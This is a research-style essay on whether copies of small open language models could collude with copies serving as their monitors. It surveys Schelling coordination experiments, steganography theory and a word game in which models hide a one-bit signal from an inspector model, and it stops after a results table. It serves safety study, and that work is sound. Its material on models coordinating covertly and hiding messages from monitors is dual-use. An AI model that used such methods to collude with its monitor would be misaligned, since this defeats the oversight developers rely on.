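# Can small open models collude with copies of themselves acting as monitors?

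## What would it mean for a model to collude with its monitor?

A model colludes with its monitor, a second AI system that reviews its work, when the monitor finds something the developer would want to stop and lets it pass because both systems are working toward the same goal. The concern is greatest when the two are copies of the same model.

A large language model is a program that produces text (prose, computer code, commands to other software) in small pieces called tokens. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A developer can load the same weights many times and run them side by side. Each run is called a copy, or instance. Copies have the same weights but do not share memory or conversations.

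Developers commonly use models to check models. Coding assistants write a program and then review their own changes, and some safety systems require a model to approve an action before other software carries it out. People cannot read everything these systems produce, and a much weaker model may not understand the work it reviews. A copy of the model that produced the work can understand it about as well as the original, and the developer already has one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that it had relied extensively on Claude models as graders, monitors and scorers while training and evaluating Claude Opus 4.6.

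This arrangement becomes doubtful if the model has hidden aims, meaning that it works toward an outcome its developers did not intend and shows no sign of this when they check. A model is untrusted if its developers cannot rule this out. An untrusted monitor is an untrusted model that a developer uses to review another model, often a copy of itself. If the monitor is a copy, it has any hidden aims that training gave the model it reviews.

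The damage could be hard to see in the reviewer's record. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of faults, and a batch of work contains 100 faults, two of which serve the hidden aim. A reviewer with the same aim might catch 88 of the 98 ordinary faults and pass the other two. Its score would fall from 90% to 88%, which looks like noise.

A copy can also be a poor reviewer because it shares the mistaken assumptions of the model it reviews. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Similarly, two accountants who learned from the same faulty textbook will approve each other's mistakes in good faith. This weakens the review but requires no hidden aim or coordination, so an experiment that finds a copy to be a lenient reviewer does not by itself show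 collusion.

### The basic terms

In economics, the everyday example of collusion is price-fixing. Two petrol stations on the same road can compete, or they can both keep their prices high at drivers' expense. Economists call the collusion explicit if the owners arrange it by talking to each other, and tacit if each learns to follow the other's price increases. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, describes a German case. After petrol stations there began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. According to the survey, this is strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, although it is hard to ascribe intent to such software.

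*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines AI collusion as agents secretly collaborating to get around rules set by the system's designer. For a model and its monitor, it is enough to define collusion as two models acting together toward an end that their overseers would reject. Rival firms, like the petrol stations, are always tempted to undercut each other, and cartels break up over it. Copies that share a hidden aim would not have this rivalry to overcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* allows for this possibility by extending the term "collusion" to agents whose interests already align.

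A Schelling point, or focal point, is an option that players choose without communicating because each expects the other to find it obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960. Two people who must meet in a town but cannot contact each other may both go to the fountain. What is obvious depends on who is choosing. A visitor who has never heard of the fountain will wait at the railway station instead.

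Steganography hides the existence of a message by placing it inside an ordinary-looking one. For example, a traveller writes home that the weather has been fine, and only her sister knows what they agreed a remark about the weather would mean. With ordinary encryption, anyone who sees the text can tell that it holds a secret.

Encoded reasoning is reasoning that a model writes out in a form a reader does not recognise. It is like a budget worked out in private shorthand, which the writer depends on but nobody else can follow. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of trouble. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) gave an early demonstration that the chain of thought could carry more than it appears to, by teaching models a simple code on a toy task. The paper also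 suggests that the skill would be hard to acquire, because encoded reasoning hardly ever occurs in the text from which models first learn.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) distinguishes hiding a message from steganographic reasoning. A model can pass on a known fact in disguise without doing any thinking in the disguised form. Encoded reasoning does require thinking in the code, but the text may look like gibberish. In steganographic reasoning, the model computes in a form that also looks innocent, and according to the paper nobody has yet observed this in a production model. A chain of thought is unfaithful if the displayed reasoning does not match the real reasoning, whether or not it contains a code.

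### The abilities that collusion would need

Even with a shared aim, two copies would have to settle on the same convention before they could act together. *Measuring out-of-context Schelling coordination capabilities in large language models* tests this with a very simple task, in which two copies see the same pair of options in opposite orders and each must pick the one the other will pick. The post treats success as one component of coordination and warns against reading it as a measure of dangerous behaviour. It counts only the agreement that appears when the models are told to coordinate, since two copies may make the same choice by default.

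Next, one copy would have to convey something and the other would have to recognise it. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) test this with a game in *For Your Eyes Only*. A sender receives two words, learns which one is the target, and writes a description of each. A receiver, run separately from the same weights, reads the descriptions and names the target. They run the game once without restrictions and once with an instruction to conceal the coordination from an outside reader. The second condition matters because it is much easier to convey the target than to hide the signal. If a model wrote "this is the target", its copy would understand, but anyone overseeing the monitor would also see the message.

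The copies would also need to plan without visible reasoning, because the developer can read any plan written out in the chain of thought. They could either encode their reasoning or keep the plan out of the text and work it out inside the forward pass, the single sweep of computation that produces each token. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models can do only limited planning within the forward pass, because step-by-step thinking depends on writing down intermediate results and reading them back. It therefore thought Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to be able to design very complex sabotage covertly or to communicate complex plans to other instances through high-capacity hidden messages. It admitted that part of this was an expectation "without direct evidence".

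In April 2026, in a risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic split this ability further into opaque reasoning, which means completing a task without relying on legible reasoning about it, and secret-keeping, which means not mentioning the task along the way. A model could have one without the other. Keeping a password secret requires almost no reasoning, yet Anthropic found that none of its recent models could do it reliably throughout a long conversation with an investigator.

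Finally, the copies would have to be inclined to collude. Researchers distinguish capability, what a model can do when asked or trained to, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. Most experiments on coordination tell the models to coordinate, so they measure capability, not propensity. Even when told to collude, a model may refuse. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) examines detectors that look for collusion in a model's internal activity, and compares agents that obeyed an instruction to collude with agents that refused it. The detectors responded mostly to the instruction, and much less to whether the agent obeyed it.

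Propensity is harder to test, because the tester has to give the model an opportunity to collude and then wait to see whether it does. Anthropic ran a small number of scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might have had reason to overlook bad behaviour by another instance of the same model, and saw nothing of concern. Its staff also spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important misses by the model graders. Anthropic concluded that collusion was unlikely. It repeated that judgement for Mythos Preview in April, but conceded that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that an earlier Claude model had done most of the grading, which means the check for collusion among Claude models relied on a Claude model. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from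 "very low" to "low", so both judgements predate the current rating.

Some forms of collusion don't require all of these abilities. For example, a monitor that recognises misconduct from the work itself and stays silent needs no signal from the author. When a scheme does require all of them, the chance that two copies can carry it out is no higher than the chance that they have the rarest one. Multiplying the separate chances together would be a mistake, because the abilities may not be independent. A more capable model may well gain several at once, and the product would then make collusion look much less likely than it is.

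### How identical weights could replace a conversation

The first ability requires two copies to agree on something without ever exchanging a word, which seems impossible. Some arithmetic shows how much information they are missing and where it might come from.

Say there are *m* possible conventions, all equally likely. If each copy picks at random, they match with probability 1/*m*; with eight conventions that is one time in eight, or 12.5%. To match every time, the second copy must know which of the eight the first has chosen. A yes-or-no answer can halve the field, from eight to four, from four to two, from two to one. That takes three answers, or three bits. The general rule is

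shared information needed = log₂(*m*) bits,

which gives 1 bit for two conventions, 3 bits for eight and 10 bits for 1,024.

Two parties need three bits of shared information to settle on the same one of eight conventions, and people usually supply these bits by talking. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that two decisions can become correlated only if information links the systems that make them, but that a common cause can provide this link just as a conversation can. For two copies of a model, the common cause is training. If training happened to leave a strong leaning toward the fifth convention, both copies would get the three bits from their shared weights and start from the same answer, while an outsider who knew nothing about the weights would still face eight equally likely possibilities.

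Two copies can agree more often than chance even if neither always chooses the favoured convention. If each chooses it 60% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the remaining seven, they agree with probability 0.6² + 7 × (0.4/7)², or about 38%. That is about three times the chance rate, but too unreliable for anything that must work the first time. If each chooses the favoured convention 95% of the time, they agree about 90% of the time.

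There are two limits on what shared weights can provide. First, one copy reads a task and the other reads a request to review, and a tendency that appears under one set of instructions may vanish under the other. Second, even if the copies agree on a convention, the author needs one more bit to tell the monitor which of two things it means. If that bit depends on something only the author has seen, it has to pass through the text.

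### Small and open are different properties

Much of the research uses open models, whose weights outsiders can download. People often call these "small open models," though not all open models are small. A small one has few enough parameters (for practical purposes, weights) that an academic group can both run and train it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Shirnin and Kudelya include in their tests, is open but not small. It has roughly 120 billion parameters, forty times as many as a 3-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, its weights fill about 240 gigabytes, compared with 6 for the smaller model. Compression shrinks both figures, but training takes several times more memory than running, so a group that can retrain the smaller model on a desktop computer may only be able to query the larger one. GPT-4.1 Nano, by contrast, is probably the smallest model tested in the Schelling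 coordination post, according to the post itself, but its weights are unpublished.

Researchers can train an open model toward coordination, inspect its internal activity, or keep a fixed version for others to check. A model's size affects how capable it is likely to be. A failure by gpt-oss-120b is therefore evidence about a fairly large model, while a failure by a 3-billion-parameter model is much weaker evidence about frontier models, the most capable at a given date.

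### What a failure to collude would show

A safeguard that holds against models unable to collude has not been tested against models that can. This weakens the central inference in this field, which is that a copy of a small model seems a safe enough reviewer because such copies fail to coordinate, and that it may remain one as models improve.

If a model lacks the ability to collude, an experimenter will see no collusion whether the safeguard is good or worthless. Because that result is equally likely either way, it should not change anyone's opinion of the safeguard. The result does show that this model, on this date, did not coordinate under the prompting, tooling or training that the experimenters used to elicit the ability. How far it applies to frontier models depends on how the missing abilities grow.

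Anthropic's audits have the same difficulty. The company tested its methods for finding hidden misalignment on misaligned models it had built for the purpose. In February 2026 it reported that the methods caught at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours, "at least in the context of the weaker models we study", but that it had not fully repeated the exercises on its most capable models, which are the most likely to evade detection. Two months later it described an audit that missed a model it had trained to evade auditing, although the company's separate monitoring detected the model's harmful behaviour.

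## Can copies of a small model agree on a choice without communicating?

People who cannot talk to each other often manage to make the same choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing their own number alone. A pair of 37s is as good an equilibrium as a pair of 50s, so finding the equilibria doesn't determine which number to choose. Two players who chose at random would win 1% of the time, but people often do better because many of them name 1, 50 or 100.

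Such numbers are Schelling's focal points, and they stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Aharon and colleagues take four such reasons from earlier research: an option may be the only one with some property, the only one without it, the one in the middle, or the one at an extreme. These reasons don't always predict what people choose. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, Ontario is the only one outside the United States, yet people in Nottingham who were trying to match each other chose Florida by a large margin. Aharon and colleagues attribute this to Florida's fame as a holiday destination.

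Economists disagree about how people get from noticing an option to choosing it. In cognitive hierarchy theory, some players choose what they like, others predict what those players will choose, and others predict those predictions. In team reasoning, each player looks for the rule that would work best if everyone followed it. These two ways of reasoning can lead to different answers. A player who expects a partner to like Florida will say Florida, while a player looking for a rule may choose "the odd one out" and say Ontario.

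Copies of a model could make the same choice without communicating or coordinating, just as two diners might both order soup because they like it. The diners would be coordinating only if each ordered soup because of what they expected the other to order. Language models often agree without coordinating. *Shared Imagination* reports that 13 models, answering questions made up by models, gave the question-writer's answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The rate was higher when the question came from the same model or its family. A test of coordination therefore has to compare the choices a model makes with a partner in mind to those it makes without one.

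Aharon and colleagues describe the choice with a formula. Each option *e* has a salience *S(e)*, a number for how much it stands out, and a player chooses it with probability

P(e) = exp(βS(e)) / Σ exp(βS(e′)),

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how strongly the player acts on salience. Take two options with salience 1 and 0. If β is 0, each player tosses a coin and they match half the time. If β is 2, each player chooses the more salient option 88% of the time and they match 79% of the time. If β is 4, they match 96% of the time. These figures hold even if nobody has mentioned a partner, so coordination would show up as a change when one is mentioned, either because β rises or because the copies turn to a different idea of what stands out.

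### The coordination index

The usual measure of matching is the coordination index, the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *n* players choose among *m* options, and c₁ players choose the first option, c₂ the second and so on, then

coordination index = [c₁(c₁ − 1) + c₂(c₂ − 1) + … + cₘ(cₘ − 1)] / [n(n − 1)].

The numerator is the number of ways to draw two players who chose the same option, and the denominator is the number of ways to draw any two players. If ten players choose among five options, and six choose one option while four choose another, the index is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9) = 42/90, or 0.47.

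An index of 0.47 is close to chance with two options but far above it with a hundred, so researchers multiply the index by the number of options to normalise it. Here the normalised index is 5 × 42/90 = 2.33, so the players match 2.33 times as often as random choosers would. Perfect agreement among five options would score 5. The index doesn't show why the players matched.

### Open models on 28 questions

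Aharon and colleagues took 28 multiple-choice questions, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, that Bardsley and colleagues had put to about 50 people in a 2010 study. Each question came with three instructions. "Pick" asked the player to choose an option and collect the points shown on it. "Guess" asked the player to predict a partner's choice. Under "coordinate", both players earned points only if they chose the same option. For "guess" and "coordinate", Aharon and colleagues told the models that their partner was another language model, but not that it was a copy.

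The study covers more than 20 models. For each question, the researchers shuffled the options into three orders and ran the model 90 times. The main results come from three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. The table gives the average normalised index for runs with no hints added to the instructions.

| Players | Amsterdam: pick | Amsterdam: guess | Amsterdam: coordinate | Nottingham: pick | Nottingham: guess | Nottingham: coordinate |
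|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama, 70B | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen, 72B | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Llama scores higher than people in every column, and Qwen does in all but one. But most of that lead is already present under "pick", when the models have no partner to match. In Amsterdam, the instruction to coordinate raised people's score from 1.12 to 1.85 and Llama's only from 2.02 to 2.24. In Nottingham, people gained 0.98, Llama 0.29 and Qwen 0.15. Llama did worse under "guess" than under "pick" in both cities. The models had room to improve, since the highest possible score on a five-option question is 5.

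Part of the gap under "pick" arises because fifty people have different tastes, so their free choices vary. Running one model 90 times is more like asking one person the same question 90 times. Aharon and colleagues attribute the high scores within a model family to low output diversity, which doesn't require the models to reason about a partner.

The Llama and Qwen rows pool related models, so they don't strictly measure agreement between copies. They probably understate it, because agreement between runs of the same model, averaged over the models in a pool, can't be lower than agreement across the whole pool. For example, if one model always answers "Florida" and another always answers "Ontario", each agrees with itself every time, but two runs drawn from the pool agree only half the time.

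The instruction to coordinate can also change models' answers without making them more alike. One Nottingham question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People's answers varied widely under "pick", scoring 1.46, but most people chose money under "coordinate", raising the score to 4.33. The models divided mainly between chocolate and money under "pick" and scored 2.80. Under "coordinate" they most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

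Hints made much more difference than the request to coordinate. When Aharon and colleagues recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, the models chose Ontario almost every time on the question about Florida. This hint raised their score to 4.96, close to the maximum, under "pick", but they scored only 2.86 with it under "coordinate". The hint is a kind of communication, because the researcher gives both players the same rule, which two copies trying to collude would have to find themselves.

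### The habit of choosing the first option

Language models often choose whatever comes first in a list. Aharon and colleagues found that the models justified this by saying that another language model would probably do the same. This is a reasonable plan only if both players see the list in the same order.

The habit of choosing by position makes the absolute scores in the table hard to interpret. If a question showed its options in the same three orders across all 90 runs, two runs would share an order about a third of the time. A model that always took the first of five options would match itself in all of those cases and in about a fifth of the rest. Its index would average 0.46, or 2.30 after normalising, in the same range as the scores for Llama and Qwen. If the researchers drew a fresh order for every run, the same model would score 1, which is no better than chance. Comparing the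 "pick" and "coordinate" scores is safer than relying on either alone, because a constant habit would raise both equally.

Aharon and colleagues found no clear evidence that copies of the gpt-oss models agreed more often when set to reason more before answering. In the logs, gpt-oss-120b produced long, convoluted arguments but still chose the first item on the shuffled list.

Extra reasoning could also lead a model to choose an option for a reason that few partners would share. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, and people trying to guess a partner's choice mostly said 2000. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b to answer as someone from Nottingham, with its reasoning set to high, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league. Many models without this prompt chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list. A player who can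 think of more such reasons still has to guess which one the partner will use.

### Two options in opposite orders

The Silent Agreement evaluation, described in *Measuring out-of-context Schelling coordination capabilities in large language models*, shows two copies of a model the same pair of options in opposite orders and tells them so in the prompt. If both copies follow the habit of picking the first option, they choose different options and fail to coordinate. This is an exploratory forum study whose author calls it a first foray into AI safety research and makes no strong claims.

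Suppose one copy gets the options "drywall, virtue" and the other gets "virtue, drywall". If both choose the first option, one answers "drywall" and the other "virtue", so a model that always chooses the first option never agrees with its copy. If a model chooses the first option with probability *p* regardless of what the options are, its copies agree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50%, the same as chance, when *p* is 0.5. Copies that agree more often than chance must therefore be using the content of the options. If both copies got the options in the same order, a model that always chose the first one would always agree with its copy.

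The evaluation has four sets of pairs:

- 400 pairs set a striking, positive word against a dull word that comes earlier in the alphabet, such as "wisdom" against "beige".
- 400 pairs set an everyday emoji against a dangerous one, such as a house against a skull.
- 406 pairs come from matching each of 29 random emojis with every other.
- 406 pairs come from doing the same with 29 items of mixed kinds, including words, mathematical symbols and kanji.

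As a control, the author repeated the test without the instruction to coordinate. Some models were better than others at answering without visible reasoning. The author gave Anthropic's models a stricter prompt to stop them reasoning in the text, but nearly a fifth of Claude Opus 4.1's answers were still invalid because it began to reason.

Without visible reasoning, most models failed to beat chance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 did much worse than a coin toss, and the instruction to coordinate seems to have strengthened their bias toward the first option. Claude Opus 4.1 showed the largest proportional gain over its control, 134%, but a gain that large can still leave agreement below chance if it starts low. For example, a 134% rise from 20% agreement would reach only 47%. GPT-4.1 Nano was the exception and beat chance on three of the four sets, apparently by choosing the more striking option.

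The models that reasoned in the text did much better on the word pairs. In the control they chose the striking word about 90% to 100% of the time, and when asked to coordinate they switched to the alphabetically earlier word 98% of the time. This is coordination in the full sense, because the copies gave up a choice they already made reliably for a rule that both could apply whatever order the words appeared in. In their reasoning, they put the words in alphabetical order. The reasoning versions of Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek 3.2 did considerably worse on emojis and mixed items, which have no familiar alphabetical order, but they stayed above chance. On the everyday and dangerous emojis, some models concluded that the nicer option was the better one to coordinate on, while the author had expected the dangerous one to stand out.

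Visible reasoning helped here but not in the experiments on gpt-oss, and the prompts may explain some of the difference. The Silent Agreement prompt includes the fact that the twin sees the options in reverse order, which rules out choosing the first option and gives the model a reason to look for a rule that ignores position. Aharon and colleagues didn't mention order in their prompt, so choosing the first option could seem sensible however long a model reasoned. The two studies also tested different models, so this explanation is unproven.

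When asked for the best strategy before the test, GPT-4.1 proposed a good rule, alphabetical order, but in the test it kept choosing the first option. In 92% of its answers, GPT-4.1 Mini recommended choosing at random. GPT-4.1 Nano, the most successful of the three in the test, could not give a coherent answer.

### Could random variation explain the exception?

GPT-4.1 Nano's result matters because it would be surprising for a small model to coordinate without visible reasoning. The strongest evidence that it did comes from the pairs on which the copies disagreed in the control, where the prompt didn't ask them to coordinate. The adjusted score measures how many of these pairs they agree on when the prompt does ask. Nano was the only model without visible reasoning to score above chance.

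Random variation can inflate such a score. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce different answers. Consider a model that ignores the instruction to coordinate and chooses the more striking word 80% of the time, wherever it appears. Two copies agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. In the control, they agree on about 272 of 400 pairs and differ on about 128.

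Now suppose the researcher adds the instruction and it has no effect. The copies still have a 68% chance of agreeing, so about 87 of the 128 pairs that differed before will now match, giving an adjusted score of 68%. About 87 of the other pairs will have gone from agreement to disagreement, but the score excludes them. If the researcher took 50% as chance, 68% would look like convincing evidence that the instruction worked, because the standard error on 128 pairs is only about 4 percentage points.

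Not every model would benefit in this way. Let cᵢ be the chance that the copies agree on pair *i*. A model that ignores the instruction has an expected adjusted score of approximately

Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) / Σ (1 − cᵢ).

If the model always answers a given prompt in the same way, every cᵢ is either 0 or 1 and the score is 0. If every pair has the same chance *c* of agreement, the score is *c*. The size of the inflation therefore depends on how random the answers were, but the post doesn't give the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness. A simple check, which the post doesn't describe, would be to run the control prompt a second time and score it as if it contained the instruction to coordinate. Any score from that run would be inflation.

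Nano's results are consistent with a steady preference plus random variation. Its raw agreement was high, but most of that agreement also appeared in the control, and the author notes that the instruction didn't improve it enormously. Nano's advantage became more obvious only after the adjustment. Nano may still have responded to the instruction, but the adjusted score can't establish that. The negative results for the other models are more reliable, since this kind of error would have inflated their scores.

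The results are uncertain for other reasons too. The controls for the reasoning models ran with reasoning switched off, so the models' improvement over the controls combines the effects of reasoning and the instruction. The author suspected that Claude Opus 4.5 might recognise the test and try to coordinate even in the control, which would hide some of its ability. When the prompt repeated the problem five times, GPT-4.1 and Nano did worse on all four sets, while Opus 4.5 improved on one. Since repetition can change the results this much, small differences between models are weak evidence of a difference in ability.

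### Results on smaller models

The Silent Agreement post discusses by name only closed models and very large open ones, such as the DeepSeek models. Aharon and colleagues did test small models, running the 28 questions on Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They plot the scores but don't discuss them, and their conclusion that larger models coordinate better comes from a different task.

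In that task, the Bargaining Table, two players assign numbered discs on a board to one player or the other. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value; otherwise, both lose 20% of the value. Aharon and colleagues matched the gpt-oss models against the recorded choices of human players. Without extra guidance, the model and the human together averaged 47.3 points when the model had 20 billion parameters and 60.6 when it had 120 billion. Nearly all of the gain went to the human players. The larger model seems to have been better at predicting people's choices, which is a different skill from predicting the choices of a copy of itself.

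*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) comes closer to the question because it tests models playing against themselves. Its open-weight models are all small, from Gemma 3 1B to DeepSeek-R1 14B. In a set of two-action games, eight of them scored below a Nash equilibrium baseline in coordination games. They also scored below it in two other kinds of game, with scores as low as −0.49. But every model beat the baseline in threshold games, where a reward typically depends on enough players contributing. The weaker models could evidently follow the rules of some games, so their poor coordination was probably not just a failure to understand the format.

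tbaylabs, in *Research update*, a short personal newsletter, reports that visible reasoning made Llama models worse at coordinating until they reached about 70 billion parameters. Only at about 405 billion did models that could reason agree more often than models that had received no instruction to coordinate. If this is right, a small Llama model would do better to answer from habit than to think about its twin. The evidence is thin, however. tbaylabs also found that some models had reasoned in the condition that was supposed to exclude it, which blurs the comparison, and what the pattern implies for larger models is a separate question.

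Even these results may overstate how well copies could collude, because most of the tests supply a short list of options, which colluding copies would usually lack. *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a forum experiment, shows how much harder coordination can be without a list. It gave five models from different developers 75 open prompts, such as "an island" or "a moon", and told each model to give the answer that the others would give. Spelling and punctuation had to match exactly. The models did worse than the author had expected, and some mismatches occurred because they interpreted the task differently. Asked for the worst country, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "None" while the other four said "North Korea". Copies of one model would probably agree more often, but they would still have to work out what kind of answer to give.

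Coordination rates can be higher in games with several rounds. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found coordination rates between 0.62 and 0.85. These rates differed little between models, although cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma varied greatly. But each game lasted between five and twenty rounds, and the players could see what had happened in earlier rounds.

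That history can account for most of the agreement. Suppose two players choose at random between two options until they match, and then both keep repeating that choice. On average they fail once before the first match, so in a ten-round game they agree in about nine rounds without having any tendency in common. A monitor that starts afresh has no earlier rounds to copy, so it can rely only on the text in front of it and the habits it shares with the author.

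## Can one copy signal to another through ordinary text?

A monitor has to read its copy's work, so the copy could try to signal to the monitor by putting a message in that work. The two would then no longer depend on guessing the same thing. But the developer can read the work too, so the message would have to look like an ordinary part of it.

### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They can write to each other, but the warden lets a letter through only if he can read all of it and it looks harmless. The prisoners need what Simmons called a subliminal channel, a way to communicate secretly in letters that the warden reads in full.

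The warden allows the letters because he hopes to fool one of the prisoners with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners therefore want a way to check that a letter is genuine. Real censors did alter messages. One changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied by asking "is father dead or deceased?"

With two copies of a model, the author and the monitor are the prisoners and the developer is the warden. The developer can also forge letters by writing bad work in the author's style, then check whether the monitor reports it. A monitor that protects its copy could not easily tell the forgery from the copy's own work.

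Copies of a model differ from Simmons's prisoners in two ways. The survey *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) describes the usual version of the problem, in which the sender and receiver agree beforehand on how to hide and extract a message. Copies of a model have no such agreement, so they would have to arrive at the same method separately, as players in a coordination game do when they choose a focal point. The developer also has the model's weights, and so could run another copy and prompt it to explain the messages, which Simmons's warden had no way to do, though that copy might give a deceptive answer.

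### How to measure whether a message is well hidden

A letter can look innocent to one reader and suspicious to another, so a good measure of hiddenness should not depend on who is reading. Christian Cachin proposed one that compares two probability distributions. *P(x)* is the probability that the writer produces the text *x* when there is nothing to hide, and *Q(x)* is the probability of the same text when the writer is sending a secret message. The relative entropy between them, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

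D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The result is in bits. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Take a traveller who mentions the weather in half of her ordinary letters and in 68% of the letters that carry a message. If nothing else about her letters changes, then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.32) ≈ 0.1 bits.

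D, the relative entropy between ordinary letters and message-bearing ones, limits how well anyone can catch the sender. Ker (2010) derives this limit from a theorem about processing information in the lecture slides *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. An observer reduces each letter to a verdict, "suspicious" or "innocent". This can lose information but can't add any, so the relative entropy between the verdicts on ordinary letters and the verdicts on message-bearing ones is at most D.

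Suppose the observer never raises a false alarm. Every ordinary letter then gets the verdict "innocent", with probability 1. A message-bearing letter gets the same verdict with probability β, the chance that the observer misses the message. The relative entropy between the verdicts is 1 × log₂(1/β), which can't exceed D, so

β ≥ 2^(−D).

With D at 0.1 bits, an observer who never accuses an ordinary letter misses at least 93% of the letters with hidden messages. This limit holds even for an observer with unlimited computing power who knows both distributions exactly. An observer who tolerates some false alarms can do only slightly better. One who wrongly accuses 5% of ordinary letters still misses at least about 83% of those with hidden messages, compared with 95% for one who accuses 5% of all letters at random.

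The traveller's position gets worse as she writes more letters, because the relative entropies of independent letters add up. Ten letters at 0.1 bits each come to 1 bit, which lowers the floor to 50%. Fifty letters come to 5 bits, which lowers it to about 3%.

A low floor doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch her, since it is only a lower limit on how many messages the best possible observer might miss. In this example, the observer can learn almost nothing from a single letter, but he can do well by counting mentions of the weather across fifty. Fifty ordinary letters mention it about 25 times, and fifty letters with hidden messages mention it about 34 times. If he suspects anyone who mentions it 30 times or more, he wrongly accuses about 10% of innocent writers and misses about 9% of those hiding messages.

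The traveller could protect herself by changing her habits less in each letter as she writes more letters. For small changes, D grows with the square of the change, so halving the change cuts D to a quarter. She could then write four times as many letters for the same total risk, but each would carry half as strong a signal, so she would send only twice as much hidden information. Under what Ker calls the square root law, the amount a sender can hide securely grows only as the square root of the space available for hiding it. *Information Forensics and Security* adds that if a sender exceeds this rate, detection becomes nearly certain as the number of messages grows.

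The law doesn't apply if D is exactly 0. If a sender matches the ordinary distribution perfectly, the amount they can hide grows in proportion to the amount of text, and an observer can do no better than guess whether a message is there. But the sender must know the ordinary distribution exactly, and according to *Information Forensics and Security* nobody knows it exactly for digital media such as photographs.

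Wang and Moulin point out in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a scheme can satisfy a definition of security based only on D per unit of text while the warden's chance of error still falls to zero. For example, 100 messages at 0.1 bits each total 10 bits. If a sender cuts the figure to 0.01 bits but sends 10,000 messages, each message is better hidden, but the total rises to 100 bits. A monitor in a busy software company might review that many changes in a few weeks, so testing one review at a time could miss a pattern that the whole record would reveal.

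Finding the pattern is a separate problem. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker studied how an observer can detect hiding more reliably by combining weak evidence from many messages, but four years later Ker still listed how to combine this evidence well as an open problem. A developer would also need to know what ordinary text looks like. The developer could have the model write many samples, but if the model is untrusted, the samples might also contain hidden messages.

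### Seven models play the game

Shirnin and Kudelya test whether copies of current models can get a message across at all, and whether it goes unnoticed in a casual inspection. They don't estimate D. In their word game, the receiver, a copy of the same model as the sender, has to work out from the sender's two descriptions which word is the target. The message is therefore a single bit, which is all an author model would still have to send once it and its monitor had agreed on a convention.

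The 300 word pairs come from research on how people understand words. A hundred pairs are near-synonyms, such as "creator" and "maker". Another hundred contain abstract words, and the last hundred contain concrete words, such as "vessel" and "hotel". The models play each pair twice, with the descriptions in the same order but a different target word each time. They succeed on a pair only if the receiver is right both times.

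The "freedom" column in the table below gives the percentage of pairs on which the models succeeded when the sender could write anything, including the answer itself. In the "constrained" condition, the prompt warns the sender that an independent inspector model will reject any description that openly gives the answer away. The inspector is GPT-4o mini, a lightweight OpenAI model that has no information about the game. The constrained score leaves out the inspector's verdicts, while the filtered score treats any flagged trial as a failure.

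| Model | Weights | Freedom | Constrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 100.00 | 96.33 | 91.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 94.67 | 65.00 | 64.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 96.33 | 53.67 | 38.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Probably open | 79.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Closed | 96.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Probably open | 98.33 | 24.00 | 23.33 |
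| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 69.00 | 8.67 | 4.67 |

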